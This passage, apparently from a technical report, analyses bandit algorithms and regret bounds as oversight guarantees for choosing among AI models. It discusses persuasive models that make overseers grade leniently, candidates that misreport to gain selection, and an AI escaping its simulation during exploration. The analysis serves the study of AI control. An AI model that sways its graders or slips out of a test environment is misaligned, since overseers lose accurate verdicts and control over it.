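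The overseer can't tell from this calculation which kind of gap it has, but it can find out by judging all eight models' answers to each prompt in a random sample. With 400 prompts, or 3,200 verdicts, the estimated share of prompts on which every model fails has a margin of error of about three percentage points if that share is near 10%. The sample also gives each model's average loss to within about 3.5 points, which is more precise than the single-run conclusion from the regret bound. However, the regret calculation needs no extra verdicts.

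Both methods depend on the overseer's verdicts, so neither can detect a failure the overseer misses. If the overseer believes the false medical answers, their judged loss is zero. The learner's average judged loss is then zero too, although its true loss is 0.10. Adding a ninth model that gives the correct answers would not help. At best, the overseer would accept its answers as well, and the learner would not favor it. At worst, the overseer would mark the correct answers as wrong, and the learner would move away from the only model that gives them.

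Disagreement between the candidates can reveal some of these failures. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, even if the overseer can't tell which. But models often make the same mistake. On the Colombian questions, the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, a collection of language model tests, two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time. Matching errors were more common when the models came from the same developer, were similar in size, or were both accurate. Comparing the best available models may therefore give less warning than comparing weaker ones.

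### The price of more candidates

Going from eight candidates to 80 raises EXP3's regret bound over 100,000 rounds from 1,824 to about 8,370, or from 1.8% to 8.4% of rounds. Judged by these bounds, the larger class helps only if the best of the 72 new candidates has an average loss at least 6.5 percentage points lower than the best old one's. The next table gives this threshold for other cases.

| Candidates after the addition | 100,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 10 million rounds |
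|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.16 points | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |
| 16 | 1.15 points | 0.37 points | 0.12 points |
| 80 | 6.55 points | 2.07 points | 0.65 points |

These comparisons are between worst-case guarantees, and the actual regret may rise much less, but they favor adding one carefully chosen model over adding every available model. An overseer could first test all 72 on 400 old prompts each and add only the winner, which would take 28,800 verdicts. The winner's measured loss will tend to be lower than its true loss. If all 72 had a true loss of 0.20 and answers were either right or wrong, the lowest measured loss would be about 0.15. This bias doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the learner evaluates the new model again on new prompts and may drop it.

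Giving the old models higher starting weights is a poor way to protect them here, although it worked well for EXP4 on four-option questions. If the eight old models share half of the starting weight and the learning rate is set for 80 candidates, the regret bound against the best old model is still about 6,840. The higher starting weight shrinks only the logarithmic term, while the variance term still includes all 80 candidates.

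Also, adding models closes the gap only if the new ones succeed where the old ones fail. Models from one developer tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so a ninth model from a different developer is probably better than another version of the eighth.

### A trusted model or a refusal as a candidate

Overseers may have an older, weaker model that they have studied thoroughly and trust. If they add it to the eight newer models, the regret bound becomes 1,989. If the trusted model has an average loss of 0.25, the learner's average judged loss is then at most about 0.27, even if the new models are much worse. Without the trusted model, if the best new model had an average loss of 0.60, the learner's average judged loss would only be guaranteed to be at most 0.618.

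This floor applies only to judged loss, so it is no more reliable than the overseer's verdicts.

An overseer may want a stricter guarantee that the learner is almost never worse than the trusted model. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that, when the learner sees one loss per round, keeping regret very small against one arm forces large worst-case regret against another. If the worst-case regret against one of N arms is at most B over T rounds, the worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of order NT/B.

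The reason is that the learner has to spend its allowance on trials. Suppose it may lose at most 100 to the trusted model over 100,000 rounds, and there are eight other models. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² trials of each model. If the models turn out to be worse by ε, these trials cost 8/ε in total, which is at most 100 only if ε is at least 0.08. The learner can therefore miss a model that is better than the trusted one by nearly 0.08, which costs about 8,000 over the whole series. With an allowance of 10, the figure rises to 80,000. (These figures leave out constants, which are large in the theorem.)

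Lattimore calls his results "elegant, but disappointing", because a learner with full information, which sees every candidate's loss, can have constant regret against one candidate and only slightly more than usual against the others. Such a learner can study the new models without using them. An overseer who wants a strict floor on performance should therefore judge all the models' answers on some prompts before letting the learner use the new models.

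A refusal is a simpler fallback, because the overseer sets its loss and needs no trials to learn it. Suppose a refusal counts as a loss of 0.5, halfway between a perfect answer and an entirely bad one. A candidate that always refuses would then be much worse than the medical models, which have a loss of 0.10. A candidate that refuses only the 10% of prompts on which those models fail, and uses their answers on the rest, would have a loss of 0.05.

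This is possible if the bad prompts have something recognisable in common, for example if they all ask about dosages. Suppose the overseer defines 1,000 groups of prompts, one of which contains exactly the bad ones. There are 8,000 rules of the form "refuse this group and use that model for everything else". EXP4 with these rules and nine actions has a regret bound of about 4.0% of rounds, so the guaranteed average loss is 0.09, compared with 0.118 without refusals. The overseer has to recognise the false answers as bad, or the learner will never learn to refuse those prompts.

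*Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (Pasteris, Rumi et al., 2024) studies candidates that are each useful for only some of the prompts and refuse the rest. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and refusing always earns zero. EXP4's guarantee compares its reward only with that of the best single candidate, which may refuse nearly everything. The guarantee for the paper's algorithm, CBA ("confidence-rated bandits with abstentions"), uses combinations of candidates instead, so if ten candidates cover ten separate groups of prompts, CBA's reward is compared with the sum of theirs.

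CBA can do this because its weights don't have to add up to 1. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate would answer this prompt, and adds up the results.
2. If the sum is above 1, the learner shrinks the weights of the candidates that want to answer until the sum is exactly 1. If it is below 1, the learner refuses with the remaining probability.
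3. If the learner answers, it sees the reward r. It estimates the reward of the chosen action as 1 − (1 − r)/p, where p is the probability it gave that action. The estimate for every other action is 1.
4. It raises or lowers each candidate's weight according to the estimated reward of its advice.

A candidate that refuses in a round keeps its weight even if the weights of other candidates shrink, so ten specialists can all have weights close to 1 at the same time.

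Suppose there are 8,000 candidates, each of which uses one model for one group and refuses everything else. After ten million rounds, the theorem by Pasteris and colleagues limits the average regret against the best combination of ten non-overlapping groups to about 0.026 per round, where losses range from 0 to 1. EXP4 would have a smaller bound, about 0.012, if every combination were listed as a candidate. But it would need a weight for each combination, and there could be about 3 × 10³² of them, while CBA needs only 8,000 weights.

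When the learner refuses, the overseer also gets no answer to judge. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) accounts for this with an algorithm called EXP3-ABS. Each of its experts consists of a predictor and a rule for when to abstain, and the learner receives the correct label only if it answers. The losses of experts that abstain are always known. For the others, the algorithm divides the loss by the probability that the learner would answer. If that probability falls to 0.02, these estimates arrive in only about one round in 50, and each is 50 times the true loss. A learner that usually refuses dosage questions will therefore be slow to detect that one of its models has learned to answer them. The overseer can avoid this by grading some draft answers to those questions without releasing them.

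### Arguing that some candidate is good

The commenter who asked Christiano about the regret bound for bandits in 2018 also wrote that regret bounds are relative to a class of hypotheses, while people care about performance relative to the truth. One would therefore also have to establish how good the class is.

In Christiano's proposal, an overseer breaks a task into subtasks for a model. He agreed that the argument depends on there being some model within reach of training that does well on those subtasks, which is what he meant by calling them "not too hard". The regret bound then implies that the trained model will eventually do well on them too, on average. The tasks may change over time, as long as a single model would do well throughout.

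He planned to use two kinds of assumption to show that a task is not too hard. The first is that the model is good enough at some concrete tasks that don't get harder as models become more sophisticated. Developers can test this assumption in advance, and he expected it to become more true as models improve. The second is that the system can do something impactful. He would then argue that the subtasks needed to do the same thing safely are no harder, or only slightly harder. His proposal is meant to match what unaligned AI could do, so if the system can't do anything impactful, there is nothing to match.

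In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano described the benchmark more directly as the "best learnable model", meaning the best one that training can find. This benchmark leaves a smaller approximation gap than a short list of finished models would, but he had no proof of a regret bound against it.

For an overseer with eight finished models, the assumption about concrete tasks is more useful because the overseer can test it by judging a sample of answers. The assumption about impact is about what a system can do, whereas EXP4's regret is measured against the answers a model actually gives. A model that can give correct medical answers may still give persuasive false ones.

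Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, raised a related objection to a regret bound of her own. The bound limits how much the user loses, judged by the user's own beliefs and preferences. It relies on realizability, the assumption that the AI's initial hypotheses include an accurate model of the user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex for any of the hypotheses, the assumption fails and the bound guarantees nothing. The AI might still learn some features of the user's beliefs, but perhaps not enough. Kosoy worried that systems of intermediate ability could be capable enough to cause a catastrophe but not capable enough to learn that they should avoid it.

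EXP4's regret bound does not require realizability, but small regret still gives no protection if the class contains no good policy.

Kosoy's solution was to add a second requirement that doesn't depend on the AI having the right hypothesis. It compares the AI with a baseline policy known to be fairly safe. The comparison assumes that, after some event the AI can observe, the AI behaves in the way that is best by the user's lights. The AI's dangerousness is the expected utility lost if it follows its learning algorithm instead of the baseline until that event. Because the comparison includes what happens after the event, an algorithm that does no immediate damage still counts as dangerous if it destroys opportunities that a better AI could have used later.

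She thought that an AI might meet this requirement by testing its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions. Such tests are valid whatever hypotheses the AI started with. The AI would take only actions that the tests had shown to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. But she also thought this might be impossible, because users may change their answers when they hear a good counterargument, and no number of tests can rule one out.

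## Candidates and environments that react to the learner's choices

Ordinary regret is harder to interpret when users change their judgments after hearing an argument. It scores each candidate on the prompts and verdicts that occurred while the learner was answering, but later ones might have been different if that candidate had given all the answers.

Suppose an overseer judges a careful model and a persuasive one, and each persuasive answer makes the overseer more lenient in the next round. The judged losses are as follows.

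| Previous answer | Overseer | Careful model | Persuasive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | lenient | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Careful | strict | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A learner that uses the persuasive model for 100,000 rounds has a total loss of about 20,000. The careful model would have had a total loss of about 10,000 on the same lenient verdicts, so the learner's regret is about 10,000. But if the learner had always used the careful model, the overseer would have stayed strict and the total loss would have been 30,000.

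EXP3's regret bound of 527 for two models still holds here. The careful model is better by 0.10 in every round, whatever the overseer's mood, so EXP3 uses the persuasive model at most about 5,270 times on average. Its average judged loss is therefore at least about 0.295, compared with 0.20 for always using the persuasive model.

### Counterfactual policy regret

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes a measure called policy regret that includes such reactions. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by following the best single candidate from the first round. This report calls it "counterfactual policy regret" to distinguish it from the measure that Dai and colleagues use for routing. In the example, EXP3's counterfactual policy regret is at least about 9,470, while its ordinary regret is at most 527.

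Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can keep its ordinary regret low by raising the losses of the candidates it is compared with. Suppose one answer annoys the overseer so much that every possible answer in the next round gets a loss of 1. A learner that keeps giving that answer has almost no regret, because every candidate does equally badly on the losses the learner has caused.

No algorithm can guarantee that counterfactual policy regret grows more slowly than T if losses can depend on all of the learner's past choices. Suppose the learner uses a particular model in the first round with probability p > 0, and every later loss is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The learner's expected total loss is about pT, while always using a different model would have given a total loss of 0. With eight models and a uniformly random first choice, the counterfactual policy regret is about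 12,500 over 100,000 rounds. The ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round all models have the same loss.

A guarantee is possible if the environment reacts only to the current choice and the previous m choices. The learner picks a candidate, uses it for a block of τ rounds, and passes the block's average loss to EXP3 as if it came from a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the environment reacts only to that candidate's answers, so the remaining losses are the ones the candidate would have had if the learner had always used it.

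If R(J) is the ordinary regret bound for J rounds, the counterfactual policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

provided that τ is larger than m. The middle term covers the m misleading rounds at the start of each block, and the last covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks contain a smaller share of misleading rounds but give EXP3 fewer chances to learn.

For the careful and persuasive models, m is 1 and the best block length is about 52. This gives a bound of about 5,770, so the learner's average judged loss is at most 0.258. With eight models and the same memory, the bound is about 13,100 with blocks of 23 rounds, compared with 1,824 for ordinary regret. If the overseer remembers ten rounds, the bound rises to about 28,300. With the best block length, the bound grows as T^(2/3), so halving the bound per round takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times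 as many for ordinary regret.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate than T^(2/3) under bandit feedback, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the environment reacts only by charging a fixed cost for each change of action. With full information, the best rate for switching costs is √T. But *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that other environments with a bounded memory can force T^(2/3) even with full information. An overseer who judges all eight answers therefore can't always restore the √T rate.

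Blocks also make it harder to achieve low regret against large classes of routing rules. The learner must follow one rule for the whole block, and that rule may send successive prompts to different models. The block's losses are evidence about another rule only if that rule would have chosen the same sequence of models. With eight models and blocks of 23 prompts, there are about 6 × 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a million rules could each choose a different one, and the regret bound no longer depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm.

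### Reactions within a round

Christiano made a related distinction in *Online guarantees and AI control*, the 2015 post that defined good performance by comparison with a class of predictors. In his setting, an agent receives an input, gives an output, and is then shown a function that scores every possible output. The output may influence this function, for example by changing the judgment of the person who supplies the scores.

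One possible guarantee is that the agent does nearly as well as the best candidate on any fixed sequence of inputs and scoring functions. Another guarantee fixes the inputs and the mapping from outputs to scoring functions, so candidates also get credit for influencing how they are scored.

These guarantees can favor different models. Suppose a persuasive answer makes the overseer score that same answer leniently, while a careful answer leaves the overseer strict. The persuasive model has a loss of 0.20 and the careful model 0.30, so the persuasive model is better under the mapping. If the same scoring function, lenient or strict, is used for both answers, the careful model is better by 0.10.

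Christiano wrote that guarantees for fixed scoring functions are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for AI control. His post doesn't explain why, but the example suggests a reason. An agent that competes under the mapping benefits from making the overseer lenient, even if its answers get no better. The same objection applies to counterfactual policy regret, because holding each choice for a block of rounds leads the learner toward the persuasive model.

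Ignoring reactions is a mistake, however, when answers change the task itself. If one model writes untidy code that makes every later change harder, ordinary regret compares all the models on that untidy code. A tidier model gets no credit for the later changes it would have made easier. An overseer would want this benefit counted, and counterfactual policy regret counts it.

The verdict that EXP3 and EXP4 receive already includes any influence within the round. They would receive a loss of 0.20 for the persuasive answer and 0.30 for the careful one, and learn to prefer the persuasive one. If the overseer grades both answers by the same standard in each round, the careful one always has the lower loss. Written criteria that the overseer sets before reading either answer would help keep the standard the same, to the extent that the overseer follows them.

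### Candidates that seek selection

EXP4's bound still holds if candidates base their advice on earlier answers and verdicts, as long as they give it before the learner draws the current answer. As with other reactions, the bound limits the expected difference between the learner and each fixed candidate on the learner's own history. But it compares the learner with the advice a candidate gave, which may be worse than the advice it could have given.

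Suppose companies supply the candidates and earn money whenever the learner uses their answers. Ten candidates have equal weights, and nine recommend answer A, which has a loss of 0.9. The company that supplies the tenth candidate knows this and knows that answer B has a loss of 1. If its candidate recommends A too, the candidate's weight stays at 0.100. If the candidate recommends B and the learning rate is 0.1, the candidate's expected weight rises to about 0.102.

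Giving the worse answer helps the tenth candidate because, under the exponential formula, its frequent gains in weight outweigh its occasional drops on average. Nine times out of ten, the learner draws A and lowers the other candidates' weights, which raises the tenth candidate's weight to 0.109. When the learner draws B, the tenth candidate has an estimated loss of 10 and its weight drops to 0.039. The advantage is much smaller at the learning rates that the theory recommends, except for candidates with very little weight.

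Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study this kind of incentive for forecasters. Each expert has a private belief about the probability of an event and may report a different probability. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the probability is 0.49 then maximises its expected weight by reporting 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen and reports 1, the two reports average 0.5 even though the experts' beliefs average 0.745.

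Squaring the difference removes this incentive, because an expert then minimises its expected loss by reporting its true belief. Such a loss is called proper. For absolute loss, Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can make its regret per round against the experts' true beliefs shrink to zero. Over a long series, their best randomised algorithm has an expected loss of at most 2.62 times the best expert's. These results assume that the learner sees every expert's forecast.

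*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that experts who care about their probability of selection may misreport their beliefs even under a proper loss. The paper uses an update that multiplies each weight by 1 − ηℓ. Suppose one of eight experts believes the probability of an event is 0.5 and the others all report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so any weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore gains by reporting slightly more than 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its best report is about 0.52.

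Their algorithm WSU ("weighted-score update") makes honesty the best policy for an expert who wants to maximise its probability of selection in the next round. It changes that probability, π, to

π(1 − η(ℓ − ℓ̄)),

where ℓ is the expert's loss and ℓ̄ is the average loss weighted by the experts' probabilities. Since the new probability is linear in the expert's loss, maximising its expected value is the same as minimising the expected loss.

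Under bandit feedback, importance-weighted estimates can be so large that this formula gives a negative probability. The bandit version, WSU-UX, prevents this by sometimes picking an expert uniformly at random, but its regret bound grows as T^(2/3). *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves that WSU-UX has regret of this order on some loss sequences.

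Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, showed that honest reporting does not require the slower rate. A small correction to the loss estimates gives WSU-UX a bound of order √(TN ln N). They also give an algorithm, LB-Prod, that uses the observed loss without dividing it by a probability. It lowers the chosen expert's probability and redistributes the amount removed among all the experts in proportion to their squared probabilities. No single update can then be very large. But an expert with a low probability loses weight more slowly than under importance weighting, because the learner rarely picks it and doesn't scale up its loss when it does.

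The next table gives the bounds for eight experts and 100,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Bound on regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSU | every expert's loss | 2√(T ln N) | 912 |
| WSU-UX, original version | chosen expert's loss | 2(4T)^(2/3)(N ln N)^(1/3) | 27,700 |
| LB-Prod | chosen expert's loss | 2 + (N ln T)/η + 2ηT/(1 − η) | 8,680 |

Freeman and colleagues tested WSU-UX on forecasts of American football games, and it did only slightly worse than EXP3 over a season of 267 games. Both algorithms received the same forecasts, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from dishonest reports under EXP3.

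Zimmert and Marinov's setting also covers recommendations other than forecasts. A company that supplies written answers would do best by giving the answer it expects the overseer to grade highest. If the overseer prefers persuasive wrong answers, an incentive-compatible algorithm gives the company a reason to supply them.

All three algorithms in the table are designed for experts who care only about the next round. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give algorithms that make honesty optimal for experts who care about any later rounds, provided those experts treat the rounds as independent. The regret is of order √(TN) with full information and T^(2/3)N^(1/3) with bandit feedback, up to logarithms. Komiyama et al. believe, but have not proved, that no truthful algorithm can improve on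 T^(2/3) with bandit feedback.

Requiring only approximate honesty adds less regret than requiring exact honesty, at least with full information. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes an earlier result for a form of Hedge with regret of order √(T ln N). The experts may care about all later rounds, but none gains by reporting a probability further than order 1/√T from its belief. For 100,000 rounds, 1/√T is about 0.003.

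### Candidates that are still learning

A candidate may also give poor advice because it has not had enough training. Suppose one model has a steady loss of 0.30, while another starts at 0.50 and drops to 0.10 after it has learned from 5,000 verdicts on its own answers. The second model would average 0.12 if used alone for 100,000 rounds. But EXP3 would use it for only about 1,300 rounds, ignoring random variation, and would then rely almost entirely on the steady model, for an average loss of about 0.30. The regret bound still holds, because the second model received too few verdicts to improve and its loss stayed at 0.50 throughout the run.

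In *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) try to compete with what each candidate would have achieved alone. They prove that this is impossible in general, even with two candidates, one of which has constant regret when it runs alone. A candidate can be designed to behave completely differently once another algorithm controls its feedback. They therefore assume stability, which limits how much a candidate's regret increases when it gets feedback less often and as larger, importance-weighted losses.

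Their algorithm, CORRAL, gives struggling candidates more chances than EXP3 in three ways:

- The reciprocal of a candidate's probability grows linearly with its estimated loss, instead of exponentially.
- Every candidate keeps a small minimum probability.
- Whenever a candidate's probability falls below a threshold, CORRAL raises that candidate's learning rate and lowers the threshold. If the candidate improves later, it can regain probability faster.

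For N stable candidates, CORRAL's regret is of order √(NT) + N·R, up to logarithms. Here R is the regret bound that the candidate CORRAL is compared with has when it runs alone. Earlier work that added random exploration to EXP4 achieved only regret of order T^(2/3), even for candidates whose own regret was of order √T.

In the example, the improving model's R is 2,000, since it loses an extra 0.40 in each of its first 5,000 rounds. The theorem requires the learning rate η to be at most 1/(40R ln T), and the bound includes a term N/η. That term alone is about 1.8 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing over 100,000 rounds, even though the order of the bound is only about 4,400. Agarwal and colleagues verify stability for standard bandit algorithms, not for language models under retraining.

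*Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (2020) gives a way to adapt candidates that learn only when selected, and proves limits on any such method. If the best candidate's own regret grows as a power of T that the learner doesn't know, the learner's regret must in general grow as a higher power. Even when the best candidate has regret of order ln T, no learner can guarantee regret of lower order than √T.

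The learner can do more if it can train candidates without using their answers. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that trains up to M of N candidates per round and uses the advice of one. The paper assumes that rounds are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the learner knows a bound on each candidate's regret after any number of updates.

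The M-LCB algorithm computes two limits for each candidate. The lower limit estimates how good the candidate might become, and the algorithm trains the M candidates with the smallest lower limits. The upper limit estimates how bad the candidate's advice might be now, and the algorithm uses the trained candidate with the smallest upper limit. After 1,000 updates, the improving model still has an average loss of 0.50. But based on its known learning curve, up to 0.40 of that loss may be temporary, so its lower limit is 0.10 and the algorithm keeps training it.

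If the overseer judges both models' answers to every prompt, M-LCB uses the steady model for about 10,000 rounds while the other learns, then switches to the improving model. To keep its guarantee, it uses a randomly chosen past version of that model, so some answers still come from early, bad versions. Its average loss over 100,000 rounds is about 0.17, compared with 0.30 for EXP3, but the overseer has to give twice as many verdicts.

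If each candidate's own regret grows as n^α after n updates, M-LCB's regret is of order

√(NT/M) + (N/M)^(1−α)·T^α,

up to logarithms, and Latypov and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For α = 1/2, training four candidates per round instead of one halves this rate. They also tested M-LCB on dosing data for warfarin, a blood thinner, with seven classifiers and two updates per round. Its total loss was 6,604, compared with 6,589 for the best single classifier.

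An overseer of language models would have to know the learning curves in advance. If the developers expect a model to improve faster than it does, its lower limit may be too high, and M-LCB may stop training it too early. If they expect it to improve more slowly, M-LCB may keep updating a model that has already stopped improving.

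## Rare and irreversible errors

A regret bound limits the total loss over a series of prompts but not the loss on any particular prompt. With eight models and 100,000 prompts, EXP3's bound is 1,824. If 1,000 of the prompts are important, a learner could match the best model on all the others, fail on every important one, and still be within the bound, with a regret of at most 1,000.

This allowance matters less as the series gets longer. If the share of important prompts stays at 1%, a series of 100 million prompts contains a million important ones, while the bound is about 57,700. The learner could then fail on at most 5.8% of the important prompts, if it does no better than the best model on the rest.

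The predictor in the thought experiment from *Online guarantees and AI control* does have such an advantage, because it builds up a lead on trivial details. In the earlier example, this lead was almost twice what the predictor needed to fail on every important prompt. A longer series doesn't help, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

Christiano called this a very unnatural way for a predictor to behave. But an ordinary algorithm can build up a lead and then lose it without being designed to. In the previous example of a changing best model, one model has a loss of 0.10 per round in the first half of 100,000 rounds and 0.50 in the second, and the other has the reverse. Halfway through, the first model is ahead by 20,000. Its lead shrinks by 0.40 per round, so Hedge keeps following it almost to the end. Hedge's loss in the second half is nearly 20,000 higher than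 the second model's, yet its regret over all 100,000 rounds is at most 186.

### Modified versions of the predictor

Christiano's remedy was to add simple modifications of the predictor to the comparison class, and a finite class can include some of them. Suppose the overseer defines 1,000 groups of prompts, which may overlap, such as questions about dosages or questions from children. Each modification copies the learner except on one group, where it uses one of the eight models, so there are 8,000 modifications.

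This definition looks circular because the learner mixes the advice of modifications that copy the learner. To avoid this, the learner chooses using only the modifications that override it on the current prompt. If those that would use model 1 have a combined weight of 0.002 and those that would use model 2 have 0.001, the learner picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. All other modifications copy the learner's choice, and the proofs for Hedge and EXP4 still work.

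The regret against a modification is the learner's loss on one group minus the chosen model's loss on that group. The bound applies to each group separately, so doing better on trivial prompts outside the group can no longer offset losses within it. Over 100,000 rounds, the bound is 670 for Hedge and about 3,790 for EXP4.

For a group of 10,000 prompts, Hedge's bound is 6.7% of the group and EXP4's is 38%. For a group of 1,000, Hedge's bound is 67% and EXP4's gives no guarantee. If the overseer cares about only one such group, a separate copy of EXP3 gives a better guarantee. No bound of this kind is useful for a single decision.

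The overseer also has to define the groups in advance. A class that could override the learner on any set of 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts would have about 10²⁴³⁰ members for each model, and Hedge's bound would be about 16,700. Christiano's examples of modifications include every strategy that humans could carry out while consulting the predictor, a far larger class than 1,000 listed groups.

### Regret that comes later

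The commenter who asked Christiano about EXP4 in 2018 also asked what a regret bound implies after training. Christiano answered that a system that stops learning at deployment could perform arbitrarily badly until its developers add corrective data, which they usually can't do after a catastrophic failure.

The commenter suggested a way around this, which is that if training had used up the regret the bound allows, little could be left for later. For example, EXP3's regret bound for eight models is 1,824 over 100,000 rounds and 2,580 over 200,000. A learner with a regret of 1,824 against some model after the first 100,000 rounds could add at most 756 against that model in the next 100,000, however the prompts changed.

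Christiano replied that using up the regret is extremely infeasible. The developers would have to know the exact bound, which they don't, and find every mistake the model might make.

A bound on total regret alone allows more regret later if the learner does well in training. If the learner's regret is only 300 after 100,000 rounds, the bound allows another 2,280 in the next 100,000. A commenter pointed out that a model whose regret is 1,000 below the bound could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating it. Repeating a task several times therefore doesn't guarantee that at least one answer is right.

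Christiano accepted this, but said that one could run the task 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of all training. The task he had in mind was testing whether another model is robust. If the tester fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests are useless, but the tested model doesn't necessarily fail on 10% of its inputs. Developers could also freeze a model that seems safe and test it for much longer. He hoped such testing would turn a guarantee about averages into one about the worst case.

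The commenter's last objection was that if the remaining regret comes after deployment, the system needs new human feedback to correct it, and humans may be very slow compared with AI systems. Developers would then have to either wait and fall behind their competitors or continue without enough feedback.

Christiano agreed that this can happen. He said it is true of any machine learning system, though an unaligned one can get its new training data from the world. He was conceding that the guarantee depends on continued human feedback unless the developers can make that feedback unnecessary. He thought they probably could, by breaking questions down until humans only have to answer very simple ones, or by removing humans from the process. He put the chance above 50%, assuming iterated amplification works at all. If it failed, he wasn't sure any formal guarantee would be possible.

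If verdicts arrive 10,000 prompts late, EXP3's regret bound for eight models over 100,000 rounds rises by a factor of 100, to about 182,000. The bound then guarantees nothing, because it exceeds the number of rounds.

### Exploration with catastrophic choices

Some errors happen during learning. EXP3 starts by using each of the eight models with probability 1/8. If one of them does irreparable harm whenever the learner uses it, the chance of harm within the first ten prompts is about 74%.

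Giving catastrophes a very large loss doesn't solve the problem. If one catastrophe is as bad as 10,000 entirely bad answers, the losses range up to 10,000 instead of 1, and the regret bound rises by the same factor. EXP3 then needs about 1.3 trillion prompts, instead of 13,300, before its bound falls to 0.05 per prompt.

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to avoid this dependence on the size of the worst loss, and Ryan Carey worked it out in two models. Both models subtract C/τ from the reward, where C is the probability of a catastrophe and τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe loses a million units of reward. Both models assume that at least one arm never risks a catastrophe.

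In the first model, the learner has an exploration phase in which catastrophes do no damage, because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate the proposed actions. It then chooses one arm to deploy. If an arm causes a catastrophe on one prompt in a million, random testing would need about a million trials to reveal it. The learner instead tests each arm on prompts drawn from a guess about where its catastrophes occur. The guess may be wrong, but it has to give every dangerous prompt at least 1/a of the probability that a perfect guess would. If a is 100, at least one test in 100, on average, uses a prompt on which the arm fails.

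The learner uses importance weighting to correct for the unusual choice of prompts, and it caps the penalty for catastrophes. The cap is harmless because any arm that reaches it is already clearly worse than the safe one. For eight arms, rewards up to 1, an error of at most 0.05 and 99% confidence, the number of trials falls from about 10¹⁶ to about 170 million, ignoring constants, and the new number doesn't depend on τ.

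Carey acknowledged that it may be very hard to find a good enough guess for every arm. The exploration phase must also be harmless, and it would not be if the AI system could escape its simulation.

The second model has no separate exploration phase, and an adversary chooses the rewards and risks. In each round, the learner picks an arm and then decides at random whether to check the choice or carry it out. A check reveals the reward and the risk, but the learner earns nothing. If it carries out the choice, it earns the payoff but doesn't observe it.

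For each choice, the learner receives an overestimate of the ideal probability of checking. The ideal probability is C/(zτ), capped at 1, where C is the choice's risk and z is the largest penalty the learner accepts for a single choice. With τ at one in a million and z = 10, the learner checks a choice with a risk of one in a million at least 10% of the time. If the risk is one in 100,000 or more, it always checks and never carries out the choice. The overestimates must not be too high in total, or the learner would spend nearly all its time checking.

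EXP3 then runs on the capped rewards. Both the regret and the number of checks grow as T^(5/6), and neither depends on τ, which Carey suggests might be around 10⁻²⁰. But with eight arms, one term in the regret bound takes about 10¹⁴ rounds to fall to 5% of the number of rounds. Carey called the bound very loose and hoped to bring it closer to T^(2/3).

Most of the protection comes from the overestimates. They must identify every choice with a substantial risk before the learner makes it, which is much of what an overseer would want the learner to discover. Carey noted that producing these overestimates would require a lot of data, perhaps with labels from simulations or people. He also noted that many AI systems can avoid catastrophes by doing nothing, but a self-driving car can't always do so.

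In 2016, Christiano proposed searching for catastrophes before they happen. In his model, an overseer can judge whether any record of a system's observations and actions, real or invented, is catastrophic. Before each real episode, the developers search for a situation in which the system would act catastrophically. If they find one, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. With a competent learner, this process eventually stops, but an exhaustive search takes exponential time, and an adversary trained to find failures might miss some. A commenter added that the method requires some policy to be able to avoid catastrophe whatever the environment does, which is a strong assumption if the overseer judges only outcomes.

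### Asking a mentor

A learner can also find out what is dangerous by asking a mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask what to do in the current situation. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

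This objective is much stricter than a low average loss. A learner with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe in each round has an expected regret of only 0.0001 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. The total regret, not just the regret per round, therefore has to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

The learner never sees the payoffs, because people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The learner has only the mentor's answers to learn from. To apply those answers to new situations, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, meaning that following the mentor's advice for a similar situation raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

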